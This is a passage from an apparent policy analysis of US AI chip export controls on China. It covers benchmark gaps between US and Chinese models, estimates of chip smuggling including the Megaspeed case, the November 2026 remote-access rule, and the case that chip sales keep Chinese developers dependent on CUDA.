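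The two sides can draw different conclusions from the same ratio of new American to new Chinese computing power. A twenty-to-one ratio is large, but it might yield a lead of only a year. The lead would grow only if the ratio kept rising, or if American developers used their better models to speed up their own research faster than Chinese developers could. Epoch AI judged in April 2026 that this acceleration was "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", and expected it to matter more within a few years.

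### The measured gap in 2026

From 2023 to about the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen, according to Epoch AI. Measurements of newer models differ, partly because testers use different methods.

The most careful public tests come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which belongs to the Commerce Department, as BIS does. It borrows a method from school examinations, treating each model as a student and each task as a question:

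Chance of success = σ(ability − difficulty)

The function σ turns the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, so one very easy or very hard test cannot dominate the score. In May, CAISI (2026) gave DeepSeek V4 Pro a score of 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a score of 1,260. Each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 has about a 93% chance.

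CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of two months. CAISI's estimate is the better one, even though CAISI is part of the department that runs the export controls, because it chose its tests before seeing the results and included some that developers could not have trained on.

The next two Chinese releases did better. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) released in June, was about as capable as a model OpenAI had released six months before, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Kimi K3 followed in July. It placed above Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in a popular ranking of text models, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that America's lead of six to twelve months may have collapsed. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American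 Enterprise Institute wrote that the model had overturned the "conventional wisdom" of a lag of six to eight months, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by British and American government testers, reports a much larger gap in hacking skills. In 41 tests of turning a software flaw into an attack, Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, while the best models succeeded in 20 on average. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* cites an earlier British estimate that open models, which anyone can download, were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months for open models since January 2026. Both figures compare open models with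 closed ones, but many of the best open models are Chinese.

News reports often give the gap between US and Chinese AI as a percentage, which is much less informative, and their figures clearly don't all measure the same thing. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index put the gap at 2.7% in April. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 9% in May and 6% in June, and called the June figure a record low. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, gave about 3% in October and also called it the lowest on record.

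A percentage comparison of two models depends mostly on how hard the tests are. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on a set of school competition problems and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On a private test of rewriting programs in another language, they scored 42% and 78%. Averaging in more easy tests makes the gap look smaller.

Measuring the lag in months is also difficult. As scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, models improve in jumps from one release to the next, so a Chinese model rarely matches an American one exactly. The measured lag then depends on whether the Chinese model is compared with the nearest weaker American model or the nearest stronger one. Fitting smooth trends to both countries' results avoids that choice, but the trends respond slowly to sudden changes.

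The better measurements up to the summer of 2026 suggest that Chinese models were roughly four to eight months behind in general ability. The gap may have widened since. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in late November that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind, partly because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

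### What the gap can and cannot show about the controls

The gap has stayed near seven months since 2023, which fits equally well with the controls having stopped China from catching up and with their having made no difference. Nobody can observe how China would have done with free access to Nvidia's best chips, so the measurements can't separate the effect of the controls from differences in money, talent and methods.

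Chinese developers also never went without American chips. They trained on H800s and H20s bought legally, and some used smuggled or rented chips. The measured gap between American and Chinese models therefore reflects only partial denial. It also covers only models that testers can access, and American companies keep some of their strongest models private, so it probably understates the American lead.

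In December 2025, IFP knew of no published model trained on Blackwell chips, and the most powerful publicly documented clusters still mostly used Hopper. If denial matters more as American companies move to chips that China cannot buy, the effect should only begin to appear in models from 2026 and 2027. Ahmed's report fits that prediction, but Kimi K3 had been evidence against it four months earlier.

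The record counts against the strongest claims on each side. The controls Washington has imposed have not given the US a lead of several years, and DeepSeek's breakthrough has not brought China level on the tests that developers find hardest to prepare for.

### Whether a lead of months matters

Cybersecurity is the clearest example of why a lead of a few months matters. If American companies have the best hacking model for half a year before anyone else, they can use it to find and repair flaws in their own software first. But the head start is short. The British and American testers also had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network in 32 steps, a job that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average it reached step 17, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, but in one of ten attempts it completed the whole attack, which four American models had already done.

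The military argument is less direct. Armed forces take years to adopt new equipment, so a six-month lead in the underlying model could easily be lost in the delay. A government short of chips can also supply its military first, and the military's needs are probably small compared with those of companies such as ByteDance. The shortage would then mainly affect Chinese businesses and their customers. Denial would still slow military work that relies on the best commercial models or on the general progress of the industry.

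McGuire makes a stronger economic case. He found no evidence that any Chinese company owned and ran a large AI data centre outside China. American cloud companies were spending seven times as much on data centres as their Chinese competitors, and Goldman Sachs expected them to spend nine times as much by 2027. McGuire attributes most of the difference to the chip shortage. He argues that with enough H200s, China could offer developing countries subsidised data centres and gain political influence as a result.

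The House Homeland Security Committee found that Chinese models are still widely used across the American economy because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best. *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026) warns that the American strategy of building the most advanced models could be losing ground to this cheaper alternative. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes Chinese developers' interest in other kinds of progress partly to the constraints on their industry, so the chip shortage may have encouraged them to build cheaper models.

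A shortage of chips in China does little to stop a foreign company from using a Chinese model. Anyone can download an open model and run it on their own hardware, as CAISI did when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on Nvidia H200s and B200s. Denying China chips therefore does more to keep Chinese companies from selling computing power abroad than to keep their models out of foreign markets.

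## Smuggling and rented computing: how far denial holds

Chinese developers can use American AI chips without Washington's approval in two ways. Smugglers bring chips into China, and data centres in other countries rent them out over a network. Renting, known as remote access, was mostly legal until November 2026. In *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Grunewald (2026) estimates that the two together probably supply almost half of China's AI compute.

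Supporters of denial argue that every such chip makes the ban less effective. Supporters of selling see the same chips as proof of demand that Nvidia could have met openly, by selling to named customers with a 25% tariff paid to the US Treasury.

### Counting smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the most detailed public estimate, puts the total computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025 at the equivalent of 660,000 H100s, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The central figure would be about a third of all the AI compute in China. Epoch AI counts chips by their 8-bit speed, so a Blackwell B200 counts as more than two H100s.

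For half of its method, Epoch AI added up the diversions that prosecutors and journalists had alleged and got about 282,000 H100 equivalents. Two cases make up nearly 90% of that. One involves Super Micro, an American server maker whose co-founder was charged in March 2026. About $2.5 billion of its servers allegedly went to a front company that sent most of them on to China, although the indictment specifies only $510 million worth that arrived. The other involves Megaspeed, the Singapore company at the centre of the November scandal.

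Epoch AI then reduced the total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, and raised it to allow for smuggling that nobody has noticed. Simple midpoints give a similar answer to its simulation. Suppose that three-quarters of the Super Micro chips, half of the Megaspeed chips and all the others reached China, that reports are 80% accurate, and that a quarter of all smuggling comes to light:

(106,000 + 55,000 + 30,000) × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 = about 610,000

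The simulation's median was 530,000. That rises to 1.5 million if only a tenth of smuggling comes to light, and falls to 190,000 if four-fifths does. Nearly all the uncertainty therefore comes from the detection rate, which nobody can observe. Epoch AI based its guess that a quarter of smuggling is detected partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

The other half of the method starts from the black market inside China. Reporters had found roughly 70 to 100 dealers, some selling a few dozen chips a month and others handling orders of 2,000. Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers by a range of yearly sales per dealer, then added about a fifth for chips that buyers import themselves. This gave a median estimate of 700,000. The estimates from the two halves agree fairly well, but they draw on some of the same cases, so the agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks.

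| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000–800,000 |
| ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology | 2024–2025 | 452,000 H100 equivalents | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | to the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100 equivalents | 290,000–1.6 million |
| SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm | to November 2026 | more than 1.5 gigawatts | none given |

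The first three estimates are not independent. ChinaTalk projected the CNAS figure forward, and Epoch AI used some of CNAS's assumptions about dealers.

Other evidence also suggests that smuggling is large, but doesn't show how large. The Financial Times found that dealers sold $1 billion of Nvidia chips, including B200s, in China in the three months after the H20 ban, according to Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*. C4ADS (2026), an American research group, used Chinese government records and trade data to identify three routes by which restricted chips probably reach Chinese users, one of which is direct purchase by universities and research institutes.

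According to Epoch AI's figures, smugglers brought the equivalent of 480,000 H100s into China in 2025. IFP estimates that without exports, the United States would have a 21-fold advantage over China in new compute. If smugglers brought in as much in 2026, that advantage would fall to about 11-fold.

### What the trade statistics can show

SemiAnalysis published its larger figure on 12 November 2026. In *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) wrote that restricted Nvidia chips needing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power had ended up in China. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* turned this into "up to 1.5 million" chips, or one kilowatt each. That is probably too many. Epoch AI counted about 80,000 chips in the Super Micro servers, which according to Grunewald would have needed more than 100 megawatts.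 That works out to at least 1.25 kilowatts per chip, and at that rate 1.5 gigawatts would run no more than 1.2 million chips.

The figure comes from a private model in which SemiAnalysis compares the chips leaving factories with those that data centres outside China report having. The firm attributes much of the shortfall to China. Some of the missing chips could instead be sitting in a warehouse or waiting for a power connection.

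In December, *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) set out the evidence that anyone can check. The value of servers that China records importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports shipping to China. Most of that gap can be explained without smuggling. China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it sends them, so a server that goes from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China is counted only in China's figures. The customs category also includes ordinary servers, which companies can legally sell to China.

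SemiAnalysis therefore relies on price. The shipments from Malaysia and Indonesia had an average value of $350,000 to $450,000 per unit, which is far too much for an ordinary server but about right for one with eight Blackwell chips. The average rose sharply in 2026 and passed the average for servers going to the United States. This is good evidence that many of the machines were AI servers, but it doesn't show which chips they contained, and the shipments may have included a mixture of goods.

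Nanos and colleagues put the value of these shipments in 2026 at $11 billion or more. At $400,000 per eight-chip server, that would be about 220,000 chips, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 280,000 smuggled in all of 2025. But that many chips would need only about 275 megawatts, less than a fifth of the 1.5 gigawatts. The rest depends on earlier years and on SemiAnalysis's private data, including its belief that re-exports from the United States are the largest flow. The trade statistics therefore support smuggling on the scale that Epoch AI describes but don't establish the 1.5 gigawatts.

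### What is known about Megaspeed

Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion or more, between 2023 and November 2025. It put many of them in data centres in Southeast Asia and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China under the new American licences, less than a third of the number of chips Megaspeed reportedly imported.

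The allegation that Megaspeed also smuggled chips remains unproven, and the company categorically denies it. In late 2025, at the US government's request, Nvidia audited Megaspeed and found about 86,000 of its chips, but could not find the other 50,000. Two of the eight data centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told reporters they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said that it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but did not say how many it found there.

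Tang reported that the Singapore government has confirmed it investigated Megaspeed over possible false declarations about servers that passed through Malaysia. Malaysia is investigating whether companies re-exported chips from its territory. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Board Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Trump Pressure* (2026), the US Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation into Megaspeed, and the Securities and Exchange Commission is examining whether Nvidia misled investors.

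A larger allegation concerns Alice Huang, a former head of Megaspeed who is not related to Jensen Huang. Two people who know her told The Information that she helped arrange at least $7.5 billion of shipments, in which Chinese companies moved about 240,000 banned chips into China. Megaspeed's known purchases came to $4.6 billion, so they cannot account for all of these shipments. Jing Yang, The Information's Asia bureau chief, told Leong (2026) in *Nvidia, Jensen Huang & China Chip Smuggling Explained with Jing Yang* that the gap pointed to other intermediaries.

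### Huang's resignation, return and testimony

Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer that Alice Huang had led, was under investigation for diverting chips to China. At the same time, Nvidia's Jensen Huang was lobbying Washington to allow more sales there.

When Nvidia reinstated Huang on 23 November, the board said it had consulted senior government officials and that his return "poses no national security risk" (Ma (2026), in *Nvidia stock soars 30% on Jensen Huang's return as CEO*). Newsroom America, citing the New York Times, reports that Vice President JD Vance helped the board obtain assurances that the administration did not consider Huang a threat and that he was not facing criminal charges. The assurances covered only Huang, not Nvidia or Megaspeed. A committee of directors was still investigating whether a foreign intelligence service had targeted him.

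Before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, Huang testified that he had never given Alice Huang confidential information and had not believed she was a spy. He also said he believed Nvidia had never knowingly supplied restricted chips to a buyer that was diverting them to China or planned to. That statement leaves open whether diversion happened and is narrower than the legal standard, because American export rules treat awareness of a high probability as knowledge and let officials infer it from deliberate avoidance of the facts.

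His position on smuggling had changed. In May 2025 he said there was no evidence of diversion, and in early November 2026 he said Nvidia had "counted every one" of Megaspeed's chips. By December he was telling senators that recent reports raised further questions about Megaspeed and that no company could stop smuggling alone.

### Why Chinese companies could rent chips abroad

Export controls traditionally apply when an item moves to a new country or a new owner. When a Chinese developer rents a chip in Malaysia, the chip stays where it is. The developer sends data and code and gets back results, such as a trained model. American rules barred some military uses and some blacklisted customers, but such rentals were otherwise generally legal as long as neither the chips' owner nor its parent company was headquartered in China.

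A rented chip is nearly as useful for training a commercial model as one in China, but Patel and colleagues argue that the United States is better off when Chinese laboratories rent chips rather than buy them. American companies earn the profits, the US government can monitor the work and cut off access almost immediately, and Chinese developers have slightly less reason to switch to Chinese chips.

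Being able to cut off access is an advantage over selling chips outright, but a cutoff comes too late once a developer has trained a model and copied it home. Monitoring also depends on data centre operators knowing their customers and reporting on them. Megaspeed gives reason to doubt that they will, since its own supplier could not at first find more than a third of its chips.

In his opening statement at the hearing, Tim Scott, the committee's chairman, called smuggling unacceptable, along with remote access from Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix). Better policing could reduce smuggling under the existing law, but stopping most remote renting required a new rule.

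### The rule of 19 November 2026

BIS issued that rule on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it, which is unusual for a regulation that the Commerce Department has to enforce.

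The rule still controls shipments of chips. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre supplying "significant" compute to a company with its headquarters or parent in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12 million across all the sites that an operator runs as one system.

- H100s: 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = about 760 chips
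- B300s: 12,000,000 ÷ 60,000 = 200 chips

This is low enough to catch any serious training project. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, which together had a TPP of about 32 million. A data centre also needs a licence if it starts serving Chinese customers after the chips arrive. Operators that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one or "face future export restrictions".

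Officials will review these applications case by case, so the rule could amount to anything from a near-ban to a registration scheme. The rule exempts the systems that online shops and social networks use to recommend products and posts. The exemption could help a company such as ByteDance, which runs very large recommendation systems, but it also means someone has to check what the chips are used for.

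The second part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is. The Bureau of Industry and Security says these countries present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter files reports. The bureau also threatened import restrictions and other penalties against countries that tolerate evasion.

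The effects came quickly. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and some data centre operators with Chinese tenants tried to sell their chips, according to Nanos and colleagues. Banks paused loans for related projects. Yang told Leong that DeepSeek and Moonshot now had more money than they could spend on available compute. Representative John Moolenaar said the rule was closing "dangerous export control loopholes" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026).

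One large gap remains, because the rule does not cover chips that have never left the United States. Nanos and colleagues note that a Chinese company can still lawfully build a data centre there and use it from abroad.

### The two bills in Congress

The Remote Access Security Act would let the government control remote access to chips directly, instead of by controlling chip shipments. Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it in 2025, and the House has passed it. By mid-November 2026 it was waiting for the Senate, and Patel and colleagues thought it or something similar was likely to advance there. It would give BIS a firmer legal basis for rules like the November rule and could let it close the gap for chips in American data centres.

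Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to address smuggling. It would require advanced chips to include a way of verifying their location and exporters to report signs of diversion. Tang listed chip tracking among the proposals that senators were still pursuing in November. The technology now seems less of an obstacle, since Huang testified that Nvidia had already deployed a system called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling. A reliable location check might have quickly settled the dispute over Megaspeed's 50,000 chips, but it would not have shown who was renting the other 86,000.

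### Whether leaks are a reason to sell or to enforce

The argument for selling chips to China because smugglers already get around export controls assumes that buyers who can get legal chips will stop buying smuggled ones. Some evidence supports this. According to Epoch AI, black-market demand seemed to fall when Washington reopened H20 sales in July 2025, though nobody knows whether it recovered after Beijing discouraged purchases of the chip.

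But about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were from the Blackwell generation, which Washington has not offered to China. Licensed H200s would be a poor substitute for them. Beijing can also sustain the black market by holding up imports that Washington allows. In October 2026, some buyers in China were paying more than twice Nvidia's planned price for H200s while hundreds of thousands of the chips reportedly sat in Hong Kong awaiting import approval.

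Selling China enough chips to undercut smugglers would probably give it more compute than smuggling does. If exporters filled CNAS's estimate of the legal cap within a year, China would receive 850,000 chips with the H100's calculating speed. Smugglers brought in the equivalent of 480,000 such chips in 2025, so China would gain compute even if legal sales ended smuggling entirely.

The available estimates suggest that leaks have not made denial pointless, which weakens them as an argument for selling. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smuggled chips provide about 3% of the world's AI compute, and its upper estimate would put the share at about 7%. Before the 2022 controls, China provided about a quarter of Nvidia's revenue. The measures differ, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the controls keep out most of the chips that Chinese companies would otherwise buy. Those companies made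 up some of the difference by renting computing power, which Washington had allowed.

The argument that leaky controls call for stricter enforcement has its own weak points. If two networks carried most of the smuggled chips, as the alleged cases suggest, prosecutors could do a lot by shutting down a few companies. But large schemes are easier to spot than small ones, so smuggling may be more scattered than those cases suggest. Grunewald describes Chinese financing documents in which Moonshot rents banned servers in China from a drone distributor, which had bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the documents. Policing trade at that level would be slow, and the licensing rule for five countries already burdens many buyers who have done nothing wrong.

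Enforcement also depends on whether the administration wants it. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's shipments to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China. If so, better tracking would not have stopped those shipments, because officials already had suspicions and put the trade truce first.

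## The case for selling: keeping China on American hardware and software

Supporters of selling would want Nvidia in the Chinese market even if nobody smuggled a single chip, because they want Chinese developers to keep depending on American technology. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick put this most bluntly in July 2025. Quartz reported that he wanted to sell China enough "that their developers get addicted to the American technology stack", while staying "one step ahead of what they can build". (A technology stack is the set of layers that an AI service needs, from chips through software to models.)

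This lock-in case combines four mechanisms:

- Code written for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, is costly to move to other chips.
- A platform with more users attracts more tools and developers, which attract more users.
- Sales to China pay for Nvidia's research and take revenue and practice away from Huawei.
- Chinese models tuned for American chips lead people in other countries to buy those chips.

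They need separate evidence, because one can work without the others. For example, a sale can deprive Huawei of revenue without tying the buyer to CUDA.

### What ties a developer to CUDA

CUDA is a toolkit for programming Nvidia's chips that includes a programming language, debugging tools and a large library of ready-made routines. Janet Egan of CNAS opposes the sales, but in Just Security's *Selling AI Chips Won't Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology* she accepts that nearly two decades of refinement give engineers a strong reason to stay with CUDA.

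Most AI developers seldom use CUDA directly. They write in PyTorch, a free framework that began at Meta. A line of PyTorch might multiply two tables of numbers, and PyTorch then picks a routine that suits the chip. That line can stay the same on a Huawei chip, and the expense of switching comes from the software beneath PyTorch.

Kernels, the lowest level of the software, are short programs that run on thousands of a chip's arithmetic units at once. The programmer decides how to divide the work and which numbers to keep in the processor's small, fast memory. Suppose a model has to perform two simple steps on a billion 16-bit numbers, which fill 2 GB. With a separate kernel for each step, the chip reads and writes all the numbers twice. That moves 8 GB and takes an H200 about 1.7 milliseconds. A single kernel that does both steps on each number before writing it back moves 4 GB and takes half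 as long. The best way to divide the work varies from chip to chip, so an engineer moving to Huawei has to rewrite or convert a kernel like this and then retune it.

Nvidia's libraries spare developers from writing most kernels themselves. One library, cuBLAS, multiplies large tables of numbers, which is most of what a language model does. A rival must replace every function a customer's program uses, and the program may stop working if one is missing.

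Chips constantly exchange results during training, which requires a dedicated library. Nvidia's library, NCCL, controls what data each chip sends, to which chip, and over which links. One slow connection can hold up all the rest. Huawei uses different links, so it needs different software to manage them.

The extra debugging work that comes with switching chips is harder to estimate. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so two chips that add the same numbers in a different order can get slightly different answers. If a training run starts to go wrong after a week on unfamiliar hardware, engineers have to work out whether they are seeing harmless rounding differences or a fault in their own code, the library or the chip. In an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Huang said that developers ask, "was it you or was it the computer?" So many people have used CUDA for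 so long that the fault is more likely to be in the developer's own code, which makes it easier to find.

Huang also said that Nvidia's engineers often make an AI company's software run anywhere from 50% to three times faster. If even leading developers miss that much speed on chips they know well, a program just moved to a different chip will probably fall further short of the speed it could reach.

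These costs are much higher for training than for inference. Inference can run on a few linked chips, and an engineer can check the results against the original system. Training requires thousands of chips to work together for weeks. According to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026), companies such as DeepSeek still train largely on Nvidia chips but use more Chinese chips to run the finished models.

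### Where moving has become cheaper

Several tools now automate part of the work of moving software from Nvidia's chips to others. OpenAI's Triton language lets programmers write kernels more simply, and a compiler can translate them for different chips. Huawei is also working on ways to run CUDA programs on other hardware, according to Egan. But a translated program still needs good code for the new chip, and Huang pointed out that much of the technology behind Triton comes from Nvidia.

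AI models can also write kernels. Patel noted that the task suits them because a computer can check a kernel automatically, by comparing its output with a known answer and timing it. A model can try thousands of versions and keep the fastest. Nvidia uses AI for this too, so its kernels will keep improving, but switching away from Nvidia should get easier for everyone.

Egan's main evidence is that American companies have moved away from Nvidia without a government telling them to. Google DeepMind relied on Nvidia chips for its early breakthroughs and now trains its Gemini models on Google's own processors. Anthropic began on Nvidia chips and moved most of its work to processors from Amazon and Google.

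Huang dismissed Anthropic as "a unique instance, not a trend". He said that Google and Amazon had invested billions in Anthropic in return for its use of their chips, when Nvidia was not ready to do the same. That explanation supports Egan's argument more than Huang's, because it means that a rich backer, such as the Chinese government, can pay a developer to leave CUDA.

The Chinese companies that could most easily leave CUDA are also the ones Washington cleared to buy the H200. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance employ large engineering teams, and some big Chinese companies are designing their own chips. Universities and small companies depend more on CUDA, but they buy far fewer chips.

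### More users and more tools

Huang emphasizes the number of CUDA users more than the cost of rewriting a particular program. Developers want their new tools to run on as many computers as possible. Several hundred million Nvidia chips are in use, and every large cloud company offers them, so most new tools appear on CUDA first. This gives the next developer a reason to choose CUDA.

Chinese developers contribute to widely used AI software. ByteDance, for example, started verl, a free tool for reinforcement learning. Huang says that about half the world's AI researchers are in China, and Fortune (2025) quotes him as calling it "a mistake to not have those researchers build AI on American technology". Sacks made a similar argument in *David Sacks, President Trump’s Czar On AI* (Hewitt, 2025), saying that China's several hundred thousand AI developers would rather stay with Nvidia but would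 start writing software for Huawei's chips if Washington forced them to switch.

This is probably the most serious drawback of denying China the chips. Nvidia would still have most of the world's other developers, so losing China would not send CUDA into decline. But Huawei's platform needs many developers who have no choice but to report its faults and fill its gaps, and a ban supplies them. The two platforms are not fully separate, since a tool can support both, as verl now does, but every tool that runs equally well on Huawei's chips is one less reason to buy Nvidia's.

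### Money for Nvidia and for Huawei

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank whose supporters include corporations, argues in *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* that the American market alone is too small to pay for each new generation of chips. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* also warns that lost sales cut research budgets and that companies with less business in China learn less about its chip industry.

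*Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), by Crosignani, Han and colleagues, found that American suppliers whose Chinese customers came under export controls lost about $130 billion in combined market value. Their profits and employment also fell.

Nvidia's recent results don't fit the pattern. In the quarter that ended in October 2026, licensed sales to China made up only about 2% of its data-centre revenue, yet its total revenue had doubled from a year earlier. While demand exceeds supply, Nvidia can usually sell a chip to someone else if it can't sell it to Alibaba. The exceptions are chips that other customers don't much want, such as the H20. Huang told Patel that he didn't expect any supply-chain shortage to last more than two or three years. If he is right, lost Chinese sales will matter more to Nvidia's research budget by the end of the decade than they do now.

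Administration officials talk more about Huawei's revenue. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has argued that selling chips to China is self-defeating because it improves the Chinese models that compete with American ones. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, replied that the sales hold Huawei back by taking its revenue, according to Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025). Daniel Castro, ITIF's president, makes the same argument in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* (2026), where he describes each lost customer as "helping finance competing ecosystems".

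Huawei may benefit as much from the experience of making and selling more chips as from the revenue. Manufacturers usually produce a smaller share of defective chips as their output grows, and more customers means more reports of design faults. John Villasenor, in Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025), argues that scarcity also makes investment in Chinese chipmaking more attractive, because Chinese buyers who can't get American chips are a guaranteed market.

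But this argument works only if American chips take sales from Huawei, and they don't if Huawei already sells everything it can make. ITIF also wants Washington to allow chip sales while continuing to deny China the machines for making chips, because it is "easier to control the fishing rod than the fish". If that denial works, a shortage of machinery limits Huawei more than a shortage of money does, and taking away its revenue achieves less.

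### Chinese models and buyers in other countries

The fourth mechanism extends beyond China, through the open models that Chinese companies publish. Huang argues that a model runs best on the chips its developers used, so a hospital in India or a bank in Kenya that adopts a Chinese model will tend to buy the same hardware. He told Patel that it would be "a horrible outcome for our nation" if DeepSeek launched a model on Huawei's chips first.

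In 2026 DeepSeek optimised its V4 model for Huawei's Ascend chips, according to Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026). Yet V4 Pro also runs on the Nvidia chips that CAISI used to test it, and engineers anywhere can write new kernels for a published model. Tuning a model for Huawei's chips may give Huawei a head start or a speed advantage, but it doesn't prevent anyone from using American chips. Nvidia also has a strong incentive to tune popular models for its own chips.

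Patel also objected that export controls on chipmaking machines keep Chinese factories far behind TSMC, so a Chinese model would have to be extraordinarily well suited to Huawei's chips before they beat Nvidia's newest ones abroad. Huang answered that better transistors explained only a 75% improvement between Hopper and Blackwell, and that most of what he called a fiftyfold gain came from design and software. Good design could also help Huawei make up for old factories, but Nvidia can improve its own designs just as quickly, so Huang's answer does little to show that Huawei would win.

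Huawei sells huge numbers of devices in Latin America, Africa and the Middle East that work together with data centres, including phones, cars and factory machines. Villasenor thinks this would also lead buyers to choose Huawei's data-centre chips, but only if American chips were at most slightly better.

Advocates often compare AI with 5G mobile networks, where Huawei became a leading supplier worldwide and American companies had little to sell. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025) says this comparison misunderstands how AI works. A phone company that installs one supplier's masts must keep them working with everything it adds for years, but someone running an AI model can rent Nvidia chips one month and Google's the next.

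Huawei is looking for customers abroad. In September 2026, Deccan Chronicle's *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026) reported that Malaysia was leaning towards Huawei for a $494 million project to give the country more control over its data. If it chose Huawei, Malaysia would be the first foreign government known to have formally chosen Chinese AI chips over American ones, according to Сизов's *Малайзія розглядає чіпи Huawei для проєкту штучного інтелекту, попри попередження США* (2026), which also reported that American officials were preparing a rival to Huawei's bid in Egypt. Huawei is considering Latin America too, according to Patrick's *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says* (2026). But in September Huawei still lacked the manufacturing capacity to meet demand and had raised the price of one of its main AI chips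 by 60%. Sacks fears that Huawei will flood the world with cheap chips once it has grown large at home, but it can't do that while its chips are in such short supply.

### The programme to export American AI

The administration has a more direct way to win those countries. In July 2025, the White House's *Executive Order 14320* (2025) set the goal of having the world adopt American AI technologies and standards. The resulting American AI Exports Program invites groups of companies to offer foreign buyers a complete package of chips, data storage, models, security and applications. Simpson Thacher's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026) explains that chosen groups may get faster export licences and that the programme excludes Chinese companies and technology.

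Companies had submitted 78 applications to the AI exports programme by the summer, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). In mid-November the department chose the first 33 packages and announced that it would accept proposals for particular foreign deals from 30 November, Sina's *美国启动AI出口计划 邀请企业提交海外销售方案* (2026) reported. The number of packages is weak evidence of the programme's effect. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It’s Not Too late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warned that the programme could approve deals that companies would have made anyway.

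The programme shares the aim of the lock-in case, but the two can work against each other. Huang's third-country argument depends on Chinese models succeeding abroad on Nvidia chips, while the programme sells American models that compete with them. A Chinese model running on Nvidia chips in Jakarta would help Nvidia at OpenAI's expense. Huang accepts this, and asked Patel why one layer of the American industry should lose a whole market to benefit another.

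The remote-access rule creates a second conflict. It covers advanced chips bound for Malaysia and took effect in the same week that the Commerce Department chose its packages. A Malaysian official comparing Nvidia with Huawei now has to consider that Washington might delay or refuse approval, although the Bureau of Industry and Security described the rule as compatible with "promoting the global adoption of American technology". The exemption for American companies only partly reduces this effect.

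### A model of the decision to switch

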